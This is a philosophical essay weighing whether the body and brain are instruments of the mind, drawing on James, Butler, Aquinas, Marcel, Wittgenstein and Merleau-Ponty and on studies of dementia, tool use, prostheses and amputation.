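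Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that the evidence from brain damage has a probability of 0.9 if the brain produces the mind. The view that the brain is an instrument comes in several versions. We might give a fifth of our confidence in it to the version on which the mind can do nothing without a brain during life, which also gives the evidence a probability of 0.9. The rest goes to versions on which the mind can do a good deal unaided, and these give it a probability of 0.1. On the instrument view as a whole, the probability of the evidence is then

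0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The evidence is about three and a half times as likely on the production view, so it should shift the odds towards that view by the same factor. These figures are invented. Someone who was already sure of James's version need not change his mind, but he does need a reason for having preferred it before he heard about the evidence.

James did offer reasons, mainly from psychical research, the study of mediums, visions and apparitions at the time of a death. He believed that some of the reported events really happened, and that a brain that lets consciousness in from outside would explain them more easily than a brain that makes its own. This is the right kind of evidence, because the two theories predict different things. If mediums regularly learned facts that could not have reached them through their senses, that would count heavily against the production view.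 But most scientists do not think anyone has shown this.

James's first critics worried instead that if each of us is a portion of a larger consciousness that a brain has let through, only the larger consciousness may survive death, which would be little comfort to people hoping to see their dead relatives again. In a preface to the second edition, James replied that there might be a separate larger mind for each person. Our experiences could leave traces on this larger self, as cheque stubs record the cheques torn out, so that it would remember our lives on earth.

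William James suggested that a larger self might keep a record of each experience, as a checkbook keeps stubs. This would explain how memories could survive death, but it makes amnesia harder to explain. If the larger self has a record of a woman's wedding, a head injury should not prevent that self from remembering it. James would have to say that she still has the memory but that the injured brain does not let it through.

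Character is a greater problem. James says that our "imperfections and queernesses" come from the brain, as the tint comes from the glass. If a man's brain makes him impatient and very funny, the consciousness that survives him may be neither, and his friends might reasonably doubt that it was him.

### Lost speech and lost kindness

We can compare the two views by asking what each leads us to expect when different parts of the brain go wrong.

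| Effect of the damage | If the brain produces the mind | If the brain is the mind's instrument |
|---|---|---|
| A man cannot move his arm but still tries to | The damage has spared the parts that form intentions | He has lost a tool |
| A woman cannot find words but knows what she wants to say | The damage has spared much of her thinking | She has lost a tool |
| A man cannot remember the last ten years | He has lost the memories, or his access to them | He cannot reach the memories, or the brain was storing them for him |
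| A woman does not know that anything is wrong with her | The damage has affected her judgment of herself | She needs the brain even to notice its faults |
| A gentle man becomes callous and does not mind | The damage has changed what he cares about | Unclear |

The instrument view fits the first two rows very well. A woman who recovers her speech after a stroke may say that she knew all along what she wanted for breakfast but could not say it. As she describes it, she was in the position of Descartes's craftsman. But a stroke usually damages only part of the brain, so the production view fits these cases too, and they do not favour either view.

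The comparison with tools runs into difficulty in the last row. A shoemaker whose knife goes blunt will make worse shoes, but he will not start wanting to cheat his customers. In ordinary tool use the aims come from the user, and a fault in the tool affects only how well he achieves them. But in frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain, a considerate man may become rude to his wife, steal from shops and feel no regret.

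James reported a similar claim by the anatomist Paul Flechsig of Leipzig, who thought that the connections between brain regions determine whether someone will be a callous brute, an unbalanced sentimentalist or a balanced person with normal feelings. James was cautious about the details but accepted the general doctrine for the sake of argument.

A defender of the instrument view might say that the man is still kind but can no longer express it. That would be plausible if he looked distressed by his actions, as someone with a movement disorder may be distressed when his arm knocks over a glass. It is much less plausible when he makes plans and speaks fluently enough to apologize, but calmly explains that he doesn't see why his wife is upset.

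Another reply is that the damaged brain gives the mind false information. A captain with a faulty compass may run his ship onto the rocks while trying as hard as ever to reach port. Some cruel behaviour can be explained this way. If dementia makes a woman believe that her son is a burglar, she may hit him with a poker without having become any less loving. But the reply works only where a false belief is to blame. It doesn't explain why a man who knows that his wife is crying, and knows why, goes on watching television.

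Or the brain may supply impulses that the user can no longer control. This fits the patient who steals, feels ashamed and steals again. We could compare him to a rider whose horse has bolted. The comparison fails if the patient stops wanting to resist the impulses.

The defender can say that the man's callousness belongs to his damaged brain and that the true user is as kind as ever. But if callousness can come entirely from a damaged brain, the man's earlier kindness could have come entirely from a healthy one, and his wife may never have met the user at all. The defender needs a reason to attribute the kindness to the soul and the callousness to the brain, beyond liking kindness better.

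The effects of brain damage show that if the brain is an instrument, it can change what its user wants, or at least what he seems to want, judging by everything he says and does. Ordinary tools can also give people new aims, as when a girl with a toy stethoscope decides to become a doctor. But the toy does this by giving her something to think about, whereas dementia can make someone unkind without giving him a reason to be. These effects still don't prove that the brain produces the mind.

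### What relatives say about patients

When somebody changes in this way, his family may say that he is "not the same person". To learn which changes make people say so, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 people for *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). Each had a relative with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Alzheimer's typically begins with memory loss. ALS mainly attacks the nerves that control the muscles, so it provides a comparison with illnesses that affect thinking.

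The relatives reported the patient's symptoms and how much various traits had changed since the illness began, including moral ones such as honesty and compassion. They also said whether the patient still seemed to be the same person and how their relationship with him had fared. Strohminger and Nichols then used statistical models to estimate how much each kind of change contributed to the sense that the patient was somebody else.

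Frontotemporal dementia affected perceived identity more than either of the other diseases did. Moral change was the main factor, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Seeing the patient as a different person also statistically accounted for the damage the diseases did to the patient's relationship with the respondent.

The result about memory is surprising because many philosophers since Locke have thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. James's cheque stubs were meant to preserve memory. If these relatives are typical, a survivor who remembered everything but had lost his kindness would seem to his family less like the man they knew than one who was still kind but remembered nothing.

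But all the survey's data come from relatives, so part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Because a daughter feels that her father has become a stranger, she may remember him as kinder than he was and rate him as colder than he is. The comparison with ALS is also imperfect, because some people with ALS develop changes in thinking and behaviour too.

Later experiments have mostly tested the same idea by giving members of the public stories about imaginary people, rather than by repeating the survey with other families. Kevin Tobia, in *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), used a story based on the railway foreman who survived an iron bar through his head in 1848. In one version a kind man became cruel after the accident, and in the other a cruel man became kind. People were more inclined to say he was no longer the same person when he had changed for the worse,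 although the change was equally large in both versions.

So these judgments do not depend only on how much someone has changed. People may assume that everyone is good underneath, and so see an improvement as revealing the real person and a decline as hiding that person. This would explain why the idea of an intact user behind a damaged brain is so attractive, but it would not be evidence that such a user exists.

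It is also unclear what "the same person" means. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that psychologists have confused being similar with being the same individual. A wife who says that her husband is a different man since his illness usually means that he has changed in ways that matter enormously to her, not that she is now a widow. If that is all the relatives meant, the survey measures what people value in each other and leaves open whether anyone has ceased to exist.

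The relatives' judgments therefore cannot settle whether a mind outlives its brain. A believer in the soul can accept every number in the survey and say that families see only behaviour. The change in the patients counts against him, and it would count just as much if their families had never noticed it.

The change in values also causes trouble for the afterlife Butler had in mind. He suggests that people there may receive advantages in proportion to their virtue. Suppose a woman is generous for seventy years and then, after three years of frontotemporal dementia, dies mean and indifferent. Butler would surely not want her judged on the last three years, because the disease was to blame for how she behaved. But if we excuse her meanness because of the state of her brain, we have to ask why her generosity should count in her favour, since that may have depended on the state of her brain as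 well.

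## Whether people use their own bodies

Butler's critics mostly attacked what his argument implied about the brain. They did not dispute his claim that we use our eyes and limbs as we use glasses and poles. Other philosophers, including some who believed in an immaterial soul, have doubted that we use our bodies in this way.

### The sailor in the ship

In *Meditation VI*, Descartes concludes from his feelings of pain and hunger that he is closely joined to his body, and as it were mingled with it, so that the two form a unit. A sailor learns that his ship has a leak by seeing water in the hold. If Descartes were in his body only as a sailor is in a ship, he would notice an injury with his intellect and feel no pain, and he would understand that his body needed food without feeling hungry.

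This fits poorly with his reply to Gassendi, where he compared the mind to a craftsman with a faulty tool, because a craftsman feels no pain when his chisel chips. But Descartes is still a dualist, since in the same Meditation he says that he is really distinct from his body and can exist without it. He is describing what it is like to have a body while mind and body are joined. Colin Chamberlain, who writes on early modern philosophy, says that Descartes uses bodily awareness to correct views of the self that leave the body out, and that he also thinks this awareness helps us stay alive. For example, a man who knew that his hand was on a hot stove but felt no pain might be slow to move it.

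The example of pain does not show that a person and his body are one thing. Suppose engineers connected a ship's hull to its captain's nerves, so that he felt a stabbing pain whenever it scraped a rock. He would no longer have to look for the damage, but he and the ship would still be two separate things. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and they have to check their feet for cuts as a sailor checks his ship. That seems no reason to think they are more likely than other people to survive without their bodies.

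Nearly four centuries before Descartes, Thomas Aquinas made a different objection. In the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, he attributes to Plato the view that the soul is in the body "as a sailor in a ship", although the phrase does not occur in Plato's works. Aquinas objects that a sailor and the ship he steers remain two things, whereas a soul and a body make one human being.

Aquinas expects a Platonist to answer that a man is a soul that uses a body, not a thing made of the two, just as Peter is a man who uses clothes, not a thing made of a man and some clothes. Aquinas replies that human beings are part of nature and that we can perceive them with our senses. If Peter were a soul, nobody would ever have seen him. But a Platonist could accept that consequence, because we say that we saw Peter go past the window even when we saw only his hat and coat.

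Aquinas has a better argument, about activities that soul and body share:

1. Two things that exist separately cannot perform one and the same action.
2. Fear, anger and sensation are actions that soul and body perform together.
3. So soul and body do not exist separately.

He defends line 1 with the example of several men pulling a boat. They move one boat, but each man does his own pulling. A Platonist will reject line 2 and say that anger, for instance, is two things, a judgment in the soul and a racing heart in the body. Or the Platonist may say that soul and body share an action the way a mover and the thing it moves share a motion.

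Aquinas answers that sensing is not something the soul does to the body. When a cook touches a hot pan, the pan acts on her hand. Her soul does not cause this in the way a sailor turns a rudder. In his view, the soul gives the hand its capacity to be affected in this way, and that capacity cannot exist apart from the hand.

A cook who burns his hand on a pan is a good objection to comparing the soul to a sailor, because the burn happens to the cook, whereas steering is an action. The Platonist can still say that the pan affects the hand and the hand then affects the soul, much as a sailor notices a leak. But then he has to explain why the cook feels pain instead of just learning that his hand is damaged.

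Aquinas also argues that if the soul merely moved the body, it could leave and come back whenever it liked. This is less convincing, because a sailor in the middle of the Atlantic can steer his ship as he likes even though he can't get off it.

In the next chapter, Aquinas considers the view that a man is an intellectual soul that uses a body which is already alive and able to sense. He says that a man would then use an animal rather than be one, and would use something that senses rather than sense anything himself. Aquinas thinks this is plainly false. A determined Platonist might accept it, but would have to say that when Peter has toothache, strictly speaking Peter's animal has it.

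Aquinas is still not a materialist, because he thinks that understanding is an activity of the soul in which the body takes no part.

### A regress of instruments

A sailor turns the wheel with his hands, which raises the question of how he moves his hands. The same question arises for any tool:

1. I use a hammer by moving my hand.
2. If I use my hand in the way I use the hammer, I must do so by moving something else.
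3. If I use that in the same way too, I must move some further thing, and so on.
4. I cannot go through an endless series of movements before I hit a nail.
5. So there is something I move without using it in the way I use the hammer.

The French philosopher Gabriel Marcel gave a version of this argument in his lectures in Aberdeen in 1949 and 1950. In the lecture *Primary and Secondary Reflection*, he says that an instrument always extends a power its user already has, as a telescope extends sight. If my body were only an instrument, it would have to extend the powers of some other body, perhaps a "mental" or "astral" one, which would extend the powers of a third, and so on forever. Marcel thinks we can avoid this regress only by admitting that my body, in so far as it is mine, is not an instrument, and he prefers to say "I am my body".

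He does not mean that he is the object other people can see and touch, a view he calls a coarse kind of materialism. He says the "am" is perhaps mainly negative, and uses it to deny a gap between himself and his body. His positive claim is less clear, since he thinks neither "relationship" nor "identity" is quite the right word.

Marcel assumes that the power my body extends must belong to another body. The Platonist can reply that it might belong to the soul. If the soul simply has a power to move the body, it does not need a second body to move it with, and the regress stops at the soul, as the Platonist also says in reply to the homunculus objection. But carpenters always move a hammer by moving something else, such as their hands, so a soul that moves the body without moving anything else is not using it as a carpenter uses a hammer.

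Marcel also asks whether my body belongs to me as my dog does. He finds the comparison surprisingly good. I have a claim to my dog, I am responsible for feeding him, and he is not really mine unless he obeys me to some extent. I can say much the same of my body. But the dog is separate from me, and I still exist if he dies. In *Outlines of a Phenomenology of Having*, Marcel says that, strictly speaking, we can have only what exists to some extent independently of us. He thinks we cannot know directly from experience what would be left of us without our bodies. This is close to Gassendi's point that Descartes had never been without a body.

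Jean-Paul Sartre makes a similar argument in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). Moran (2010) explains in *Revisiting Sartre's Ontology of Embodiment in Being and Nothingness* that Sartre's chapter on the body has three parts. The first is about the body as we live it, the second is about the body as other people encounter it, and the third is, roughly, about our awareness that our bodies are objects for others.

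Sartre thinks the view of the body as an instrument comes from confusing the body as I live it with the body as others see it. When I watch a surgeon, I see one thing, a hand, using another, a scalpel. If I picture my own hand in the same way, it becomes a tool that I need another tool to handle. But I don't experience my hand this way when I hold the scalpel myself. *Sartre on Bodily Transparency* quotes his claim that the body does not belong to the objects "which I know and which I utilize". The article defends his view that we are primarily aware of our bodies without making them objects of our attention. Sartre's phrase for this, quoted in Epoché Magazine (2021), is "I exist my body."

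Sartre is right that a surgeon normally attends to the patient and not to her own hand, but this does not show that she isn't using her hand. An experienced driver uses the clutch without attending to it. The regress is the better argument, because it applies however closely we attend to our hands.

### Raising an arm

The regress has to end with something we just do. Ludwig Wittgenstein gives the standard example in section 614 of *Philosophical Investigations*. He says that when he raises his arm voluntarily, he does not use any instrument to make it move, and that his wish is not such an instrument either. Anyone can check that wishing doesn't move the arm by sitting still and wishing hard that it would go up. Wishing is more like what a golfer does after she has hit the ball, when she can no longer affect where it goes.

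Wittgenstein also says that we are not spectators of our own movements. If a man decides to ring a bell at five o'clock, he raises his arm when the clock strikes. It would be wrong to say that he sees his arm go up, and he is not surprised by the movement. A sailor who turns the wheel, by contrast, may be surprised if the ship responds, particularly if the rudder has been giving trouble.

In 1965 the American philosopher Arthur Danto introduced the term "basic action" for things like raising an arm. A basic action is one that I do not cause by doing something else. Moving a stone by pushing it is not basic, because my pushing causes the stone to move. Danto argued that if people perform any actions at all, they must perform some basic ones, since otherwise nobody could begin to act. *Action and Aberration* explains the idea by saying that we usually raise our arms "just like that".

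The same movement can be a basic action for one person and not for another. Most people can move their ears only by pushing them with a finger, but a few can simply wiggle them.

George's *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement* quotes Donald Davidson's conclusion: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." On this view, a woman who votes by raising her arm has only to raise it, and the other people in the room count the vote.

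But perhaps we do something even before we move our bodies. Wittgenstein asks what remains of my raising my arm once we take away the arm's upward movement. One answer is that I tried to raise it. He mentions a laboratory subject who has his eyes shut and an electric current passing through him, and who says he is moving his arm up and down when it is not moving. We would naturally say that this man tried to move his arm and failed. If so, people who succeed probably try too, and they may raise their arms *by* trying to.

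Wittgenstein replies that when he raises his arm he does not usually try to raise it. We do talk this way, but that may be only because mentioning trying would be misleading when nothing was difficult. I think we can leave open whether he tries, because trying is not an instrument either. A woman who tries to lift a trunk does not take hold of her effort and apply it to the trunk. If we raise our arms by trying, the regress still ends, one step earlier.

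### How much of the body the regress reaches

David Hume pointed out that, according to anatomists, the will acts first on nerves and muscles, which pass the motion along to the arm. A dualist can use this to argue that the mind directly moves only a small part of the brain (Descartes thought it was the pineal gland) and that everything else is machinery. The regress would then end inside the skull, and the arm would be an instrument after all.

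"Directly" is ambiguous, because the first event in the chain of causes need not be the first thing the person does. When a woman raises her arm, something happens in her brain before the arm goes up. But she does not raise her arm by making her neurons fire, in the way that she moves a stone by pushing it. If a doctor asked her to make those neurons fire, she would have to do it by raising her arm. Similarly, most people who want to tense their biceps do it by bending an elbow.

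The regress is about what we do by doing something else, so it ends at the arm, or at trying to move it. The dualist can accept this and say that we should look at the chain of causes if we want to know where the mind meets the body. A materialist who thinks that a person is a brain can say the same. To show that they are both wrong, and that a person's whole body is part of her, we would need to add something like this:

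1. A person moves her limbs without using anything else to move them.
2. Whatever a person moves in this way is part of her.
3. So her limbs are part of her.
4. If some parts of a living organism are part of her, all of its parts are.
5. So her whole body is part of her.

Line 2 is doubtful. If a woman could bend spoons just by deciding to, the spoons would not become part of her. The dualist thinks that each of us acts on a brain in a similar way.

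We could strengthen line 2 by adding that she must also feel the thing from the inside, which rules out the spoons. Marcel thought that feeling was important for a related reason. If I had to use my body to feel my body, the regress would begin again, so he suggests that we feel without any instrument. Needing a thing in order to feel is not the same as using it. A dentist can stop a toothache by numbing a nerve, which shows that the patient needed the nerve to feel the tooth, but she needed oxygen in the same way without using it as an instrument.

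Even with this addition, the argument needs line 4, because a woman does not move her liver at will and normally doesn't feel it. Someone who already thinks that people are living organisms will find line 4 obvious, but a Platonist will not. The conclusion is only that her body is part of her, so Aquinas would accept it and add that she also has an intellect whose activity does not depend on any organ.

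### The blind man's cane

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1945) offers a positive account of the body, which most of these arguments do not. In *Phenomenology of Perception*, he describes it as what we perceive and act *from*. I can walk round a table and look at its back, but I cannot walk round my own body. To observe my body as I observe the table, he says, I would need a second body, and I could not observe that one.

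He makes a similar point about movement. A mechanic who wants to loosen a nut has to find his spanner, pick it up and carry it to the nut. But when the mechanic reaches for a cup of tea, he does not first have to find his hand, and he moves it towards the cup without working out where it started.

Merleau-Ponty's best-known example is a blind man's cane. When the man first uses the cane, he may notice it pressing against his palm and have to work out what is in front of him. Once he is used to it, he notices the kerb and not the cane. Merleau-Ponty says that the man now perceives with the cane instead of perceiving it as an object.

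Wittgenstein discusses a similar case and asks what it means to say that we feel a thing's hardness in the tip of a stick. Part of the answer is that we look at the tip and not at our hand, and say that there is something hard over there. He contrasts this with a patient who says that his pain is in his wrist and not in his hand, which leads the doctor to examine the wrist. No doctor would examine a man's cane because he said that he felt the kerb at the end of it.

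So a cane can do some of what the body does in perception, but not all of it. A blind man does not get hurt when somebody steps on his cane, and he can leave it in another room, whatever laboratory studies of canes and rakes may show about his brain.

The example also makes it harder to infer that we *are* our bodies. If the man can perceive from the tip of a cane that is not part of him, he might also perceive from a body that is not part of him. A Platonist could say that the body is like a cane we have used for so long that we have forgotten picking it up.

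Merleau-Ponty could answer that we get used to a cane by holding it, and we need a body to hold it with. Babies do have to learn to reach for things, but they have no earlier stage in which they could act without a body. This difference between the body and the cane explains why it sounds odd to say that the mechanic uses his hand to reach for his tea. But it describes how living people perceive and act, and a dualist can accept that description while denying that it tells us what we are.

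### A numb arm, a dancer and a cursor

In the sense of "use" that starts the regress, a person uses a thing if she moves or operates it by doing something else and does something further with it. Do people ever use their own bodies in that sense?

Suppose a woman has slept on her left arm and wakes unable to feel or move it. She picks it up with her right hand and puts it on top of the blanket. She is handling the arm as she might a pillow, but she isn't yet using it for anything. Then the alarm clock goes off and she drops the arm on the button. Now she has literally used her left arm as a tool. She did not use her right hand in that sense, because she simply moved it.

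This does not help the Platonist much. She used the arm, but it was also part of her living body, and in a few minutes she would have pins and needles in it. The example suggests that Marcel gave too much weight to control. He says that if I lost all control of my body through illness, it would tend to stop being mine. But if her husband knelt on the numb arm, he would be kneeling on her, not just on something that belonged to her, such as her glasses.

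Another view, Marcel's, fits the case better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gabriel (-Honoré) Marcel*, he thought my body is both something I have and something I am, and that neither description is enough alone.

Wittgenstein describes an odder case, halfway between a numb arm and a normal one. If we cross our fingers in a certain way, we may be unable to move a finger that someone points to until he touches it. The touch only enables us to move the finger ourselves, so we are not using the finger as the woman used her arm.

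A dancer in training also acts on her own body. She stretches the back of her leg by leaning forward over it, and she strengthens her feet by rising onto her toes a hundred times. She changes one part of her body by moving another, but at this stage her muscles are less like a violin than like the wood that someone is making into one, because they are what she is working on.

A dancer may say that her body is her instrument. She looks after it as carefully as a violinist looks after a violin, and the quality of her performance depends on it. But a violinist plays by moving her arms, whereas a dancer does not have to move anything else in order to move her legs. So she does not literally use her body, unless "using" it only means directing it towards an end, and in that sense people also use their minds. Training can even remove a use. A beginner may have to turn by thinking separately about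 her head, arms and feet, but after some years she can turn without thinking about each of them.

The last case is a paralysed man learning to move a cursor on a screen. Surgeons have put electrodes in a part of his brain that controls movement, and a computer turns the signals into cursor movements. At first, perhaps, he moves the cursor left by imagining moving his hand to the left. Because he moves the cursor by doing something else, he is literally using the equipment, as someone else might use a mouse.

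With practice he may stop thinking about his hand and simply move the cursor to the letter he wants. If so, moving the cursor has become something like a basic action for him, although the cursor is only a patch of light. This is another reason to doubt that whatever we move directly is part of us. But we could also say that he still uses the equipment and has stopped noticing it, as the driver has with his clutch. The choice depends on whether "by doing something else" covers only what he does deliberately or also what his brain has learned to do automatically.

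He needs his brain to move the cursor, as does everyone who uses a mouse, but he is not using it as a tool, because he does nothing *to* his brain in order to move the cursor. He would come closer if he watched a live display of his brain activity and learned to make a line on the display rise by imagining a tune. If engineers then connected the line to his front door, he could open the door by changing his brain activity. But he would be imagining the tune with the same brain, and he would not have to use anything else to imagine it.

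## What experiments on tools and artificial limbs show

The regress of instruments counts against Butler's premise that our arms and a pole are related to us in the same way, differing at most in degree. But the case of the paralysed man who learns to move a cursor suggests that practice can make using a tool more like moving a limb. If a practised user's brain dealt with a tool just as it deals with a limb, the difference between them would begin to look like one of degree.

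Even a clear result of that kind would help Butler less than he might hope. He wanted to show that an arm is like a pole, so losing it does not threaten its owner. The experiment would instead show that a pole can become like an arm, which someone who thinks a person is a living body could accept.

Using a tool might change both the body schema and how the brain represents peripersonal space, the area around the body within reach. The body schema is the brain's working model of the body's size and position, which guides our movements mostly without our noticing. A boy who has just grown three inches may keep knocking over glasses because his body schema still reflects his old size, even though he knows how tall he is. *Practice-dependent changes in body representation but not in reaching distance*, a study of virtual tools, assigns such conscious knowledge to a separate "body image".

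The idea that tools can enter the body schema is over a century old. As *Against cortical reorganisation* recounts, the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes suggested in a 1911 lecture that the schema can take in any object that matters to our movements. One of their examples was the feather in a woman's hat.

### A rake, a grabber and a rod

In 1996 Atsushi Iriki and colleagues reported an experiment that seemed to show this in monkeys. Japanese macaques do not normally use tools in the wild, but *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, a later paper from Iriki's group, says that they learn to pull in food with a rake after two weeks of intensive training. In the 1996 experiment, the researchers recorded from neurons in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, that respond both when something touches the hand and when the monkey sees something near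 the hand.

After a monkey had used the rake, these neurons also responded to the sight of things it could reach only with the rake. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, the effect faded when the monkey went back to taking the food by hand.

Iriki's group concluded that the rake had become part of the monkey's body schema. The review *Tool-use: An open window into body representation and its plasticity* instead interprets the result as a change in peripersonal space, because the neurons had come to respond to the area that the monkey could newly reach. This seems the safer reading. When a woman stands on a stool, her brain needs to register that she can now reach the top shelf, but we wouldn't infer that it represents the stool as part of her leg.

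To show that the body schema itself changes, an experiment has to measure something about the body and not just the space around it. Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues (2009), in *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, studied how people move after putting down a tool. Participants reached for a block 35 centimetres away with a bare hand, spent some time picking it up with a 40-centimetre mechanical grabber, then reached for it with a bare hand again.

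In the first experiment, with 14 people, reaches made after using the grabber took longer, and the hand had a lower top speed and took longer to get to it. Another 18 people showed five of the six changes. The way they closed their fingers on the block did not change, which makes sense if the grabber had affected the brain's estimate of the arm but not of the hand. People also pointed more slowly afterwards, although they had never pointed with the grabber. Tiredness does not seem to explain this, because 17 people who trained with a 300-gram weight on the wrist, as heavy as the grabber, moved as they had before.

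Reaching may be slower after using a clumsy grabber simply because the person keeps moving carefully for a while. But people with naturally long arms reach in a similar way, with a lower top speed that comes later in the movement, so the pattern at least fits the idea that the brain had lengthened its model of the arm.

The most direct evidence came from 12 blindfolded people who pointed with their left hands to where they felt touches on their right arms. After using a grabber, they placed the elbow and the middle fingertip farther apart than before. Cardinali and colleagues had predicted this, but the sample was small.

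Luke Miller and colleagues (2018) tested whether people can also feel with a tool, and found that people holding a wooden rod could tell accurately where along its length something had struck it. A rod vibrates differently depending on where it is struck, and a computer model of the hand suggested that its nerve endings could detect the difference very quickly. Merleau-Ponty's remarks about the blind man's cane therefore have some basis in physics.

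But the nerve endings are all in the hand, just as a doctor who locates a patient's chest trouble through a stethoscope has no nerves in the tube. People's accuracy with the rod therefore does not show that the brain has a map of the rod like its map of the skin. Peviani (2024), in *Tool use fine-tunes arm and tool maps*, wrote that it was still unknown how far the two are comparable.

### Attention and failed replications

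Some of these results may have a simpler explanation, which is that people respond more strongly to whatever happens at the working end of a tool because they are paying attention to it. Holmes, Sanabria and colleagues (2007), in *Tool-use*, compared this explanation with the idea that tools stretch peripersonal space. Participants judged touches while lights appeared on one side or the other. Lights on the right had more effect on those who held a single tool on the right, but the difference between the sides disappeared when they held a tool in each hand. Holmes and colleagues concluded that a tool draws attention to the side where the person is holding its tip.

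Pooled data from seven experiments with this kind of task also show no sign that peripersonal space literally stretches. But the effects are small, the experiments had little power to detect them, and the task may not measure peripersonal space at all.

The location of the effect along the tool also matters. Saneyoshi, Takayama and Michimata (2023), in *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip*, asked people to spot targets on a display. With empty hands, they did better when a target appeared near the hand. They lost this advantage when they held something like a hockey stick. After training with the stick, they did better near the stick, but the advantage near the hand did not return. If the stick had made the arm longer, we would expect the advantage to spread along it without leaving the hand. Instead, the advantage seems to have moved from the hand to the stick.

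Attention doesn't easily explain why blindfolded people would place their elbows and fingertips farther apart, so it matters whether other researchers can reproduce that result. *Just a tool after all?*, a dissertation at Oregon State University, describes three attempts with a 40-centimetre grabber, all pre-registered, which means that the plan was on record before data collection. Participants reached for things and located points on their own arms before and after using the grabber, some in virtual reality and some, in the last study, in a real setting. The results favoured the view that the grabber had no effect.

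Other researchers have had mixed results. In a 2012 study included in the systematic review *Body Schema plasticity of the arm*, people estimated the midpoint of their forearms before and after working with a tool, and their estimates changed as they would if the arm felt longer. But when 66 people used a tool to gather and sort objects at speed, neither their estimates of the midpoint nor their judgments of distances on the skin changed. *Practice-dependent changes in body representation but not in reaching distance* reports that how people represented their bodies changed, but how far they thought they could reach did not.

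Four small experiments from one team and three from a dissertation cannot settle the matter. The effect may be real but depend on details of the task that nobody has identified. It is fairly safe to say that people attend to the working end of a tool they are holding. But Butler's premise would need a few minutes with a grabber to make the brain represent the arm as longer, and that is still disputed.

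### Artificial hands

A few minutes may be too short a test. Someone who has worn an artificial hand for twenty years has had far more practice, and the device replaces a hand instead of adding to one. Only about 45 per cent of people who have lost an arm use a prosthesis regularly, so many engineers hope that a prosthesis will be easier to use if its wearer's brain treats it as a hand. *Talking with Your (Artificial) Hands* points out that there was little evidence linking the way the brain treats a prosthesis to everyday behaviour.

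An earlier study, *Artificial limb representation in amputees*, found that when people with one hand looked at pictures of prostheses, visual areas of the brain that respond especially to hands were more active in those who relied more on their own prosthesis. This could mean that the brain was treating a prosthesis as a hand. But these areas partly overlap with areas that respond to hand-held tools, so the brain could also have been treating it as a tool or as something else.

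In *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?*, Maimon-Mor and Makin (2020) scanned the brains of 32 people who were missing a hand and 24 people with two hands while they looked at pictures of hands, tools, cosmetic prostheses that resemble hands, and working prostheses such as hooks. For each person, the researchers found the part of the visual brain that responded most to bodies and measured how much its pattern of activity differed between the kinds of picture.

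In people with two hands, the pattern for each kind of prosthesis was close to the pattern for what it looked like, which was a hand for a cosmetic prosthesis and a tool for a hook. In people missing a hand, the patterns for the two kinds of prosthesis were closer to each other than to the patterns for hands or tools. Their patterns for prostheses were no more hand-like than those of people with two hands, and the data were about five times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did.

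The separate category was also clearer in people who used a prosthesis more in daily life. The correlation was 0.43, so the two measures shared a little under a fifth of their variance. Daily use had no relation to how hand-like the pattern was.

To test whether the brain treats a person's own prosthesis differently from other prostheses, Maimon-Mor and Makin showed 26 of the participants pictures of the one they wore. The pattern of brain activity was less like the pattern for a hand than it was when people with two hands looked at a similar device. It was also less like the pattern for a tool, but this result became unreliable when the researchers matched the devices by appearance.

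In this part of the brain, regular users of a prosthesis seem to acquire a new category for it, rather as a birdwatcher sees warblers where other people see small brown birds. If limbs and tools differed only in degree, we might expect practice to make the brain represent the prosthesis less like a tool and more like a hand, but that does not happen here.

Maimon-Mor and Makin acknowledge that their study has limits. Participants were looking at still pictures, not using their prostheses, and brain areas that plan movements may work differently. The brain may also represent a prosthesis as a body part, but not as a hand. And because participants weren't randomly assigned to use a prosthesis a lot or a little, we can't be certain from the correlation whether use changes the brain or whether people with a certain kind of brain use their prostheses more.

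### What happens when the hand is gone

For a long time neuroscience seemed to contradict Butler's claim that a man who loses a limb keeps his power of moving. A strip of the brain called the primary somatosensory cortex contains a map of the body, with the hand near the face. Experiments on monkeys suggested that after a hand is amputated, neighbouring parts of the map take over the hand's area.

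Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, tested this by scanning the same people before and after they had an arm amputated. Over seven years, the team recruited 18 candidates and completed the tests with three. They scanned each person twice before the operation and again three and six months after it. They also scanned one person a year and a half after the operation and another after five years.

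In the scanner, the participants tapped their fingers one at a time, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the amputation they tapped the fingers of their phantom hands, which all three could still feel and move. Muscles in what was left of the arm contracted when they tried to move the missing fingers, and trying produced brain activity that imagining did not, which shows that they were not just imagining the movement.

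The brain's map of the hand hardly changed. For each finger, the pattern of activity six months after the operation closely resembled the pattern before it, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.91. A computer program trained on the earlier scans to tell the fingers apart could also tell the phantom fingers apart. At the final scan it was about 90 per cent accurate for two participants and 67 per cent for the third, who had come back after five years and had poor control of the hand even before losing it. The brain area for the lips had not spread into the hand's area, either in these participants or in 26 other people who had lost a hand or arm, on average more than twenty years earlier.

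Three people is a very small sample, and some analyses suggested that the finger patterns had become slightly less distinct. But each participant served as their own comparison, which was not possible in earlier studies of amputees. Schone and colleagues also explain how those studies could have gone wrong. Researchers compared only the remaining body parts to see which made the hand area respond most, and monkeys could not report that they still felt a missing hand.

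This supports Butler's claim about limbs surprisingly well. These three people lost the means of grasping a cup but kept, in their brains, much of what they had used to control their fingers. The result therefore doesn't suggest that they could do without their brains as well.

Hands also differ from tools in that an amputee may feel a missing hand cramp, whereas a carpenter who loses his hammer may miss it but does not feel it cramp. Long use cannot be the whole explanation, because Maimon-Mor and Makin mention findings that people born without either hand still have a normal visual representation of hands. These findings count against a reply Butler could make, that the carpenter has had his hand for longer than his hammer.

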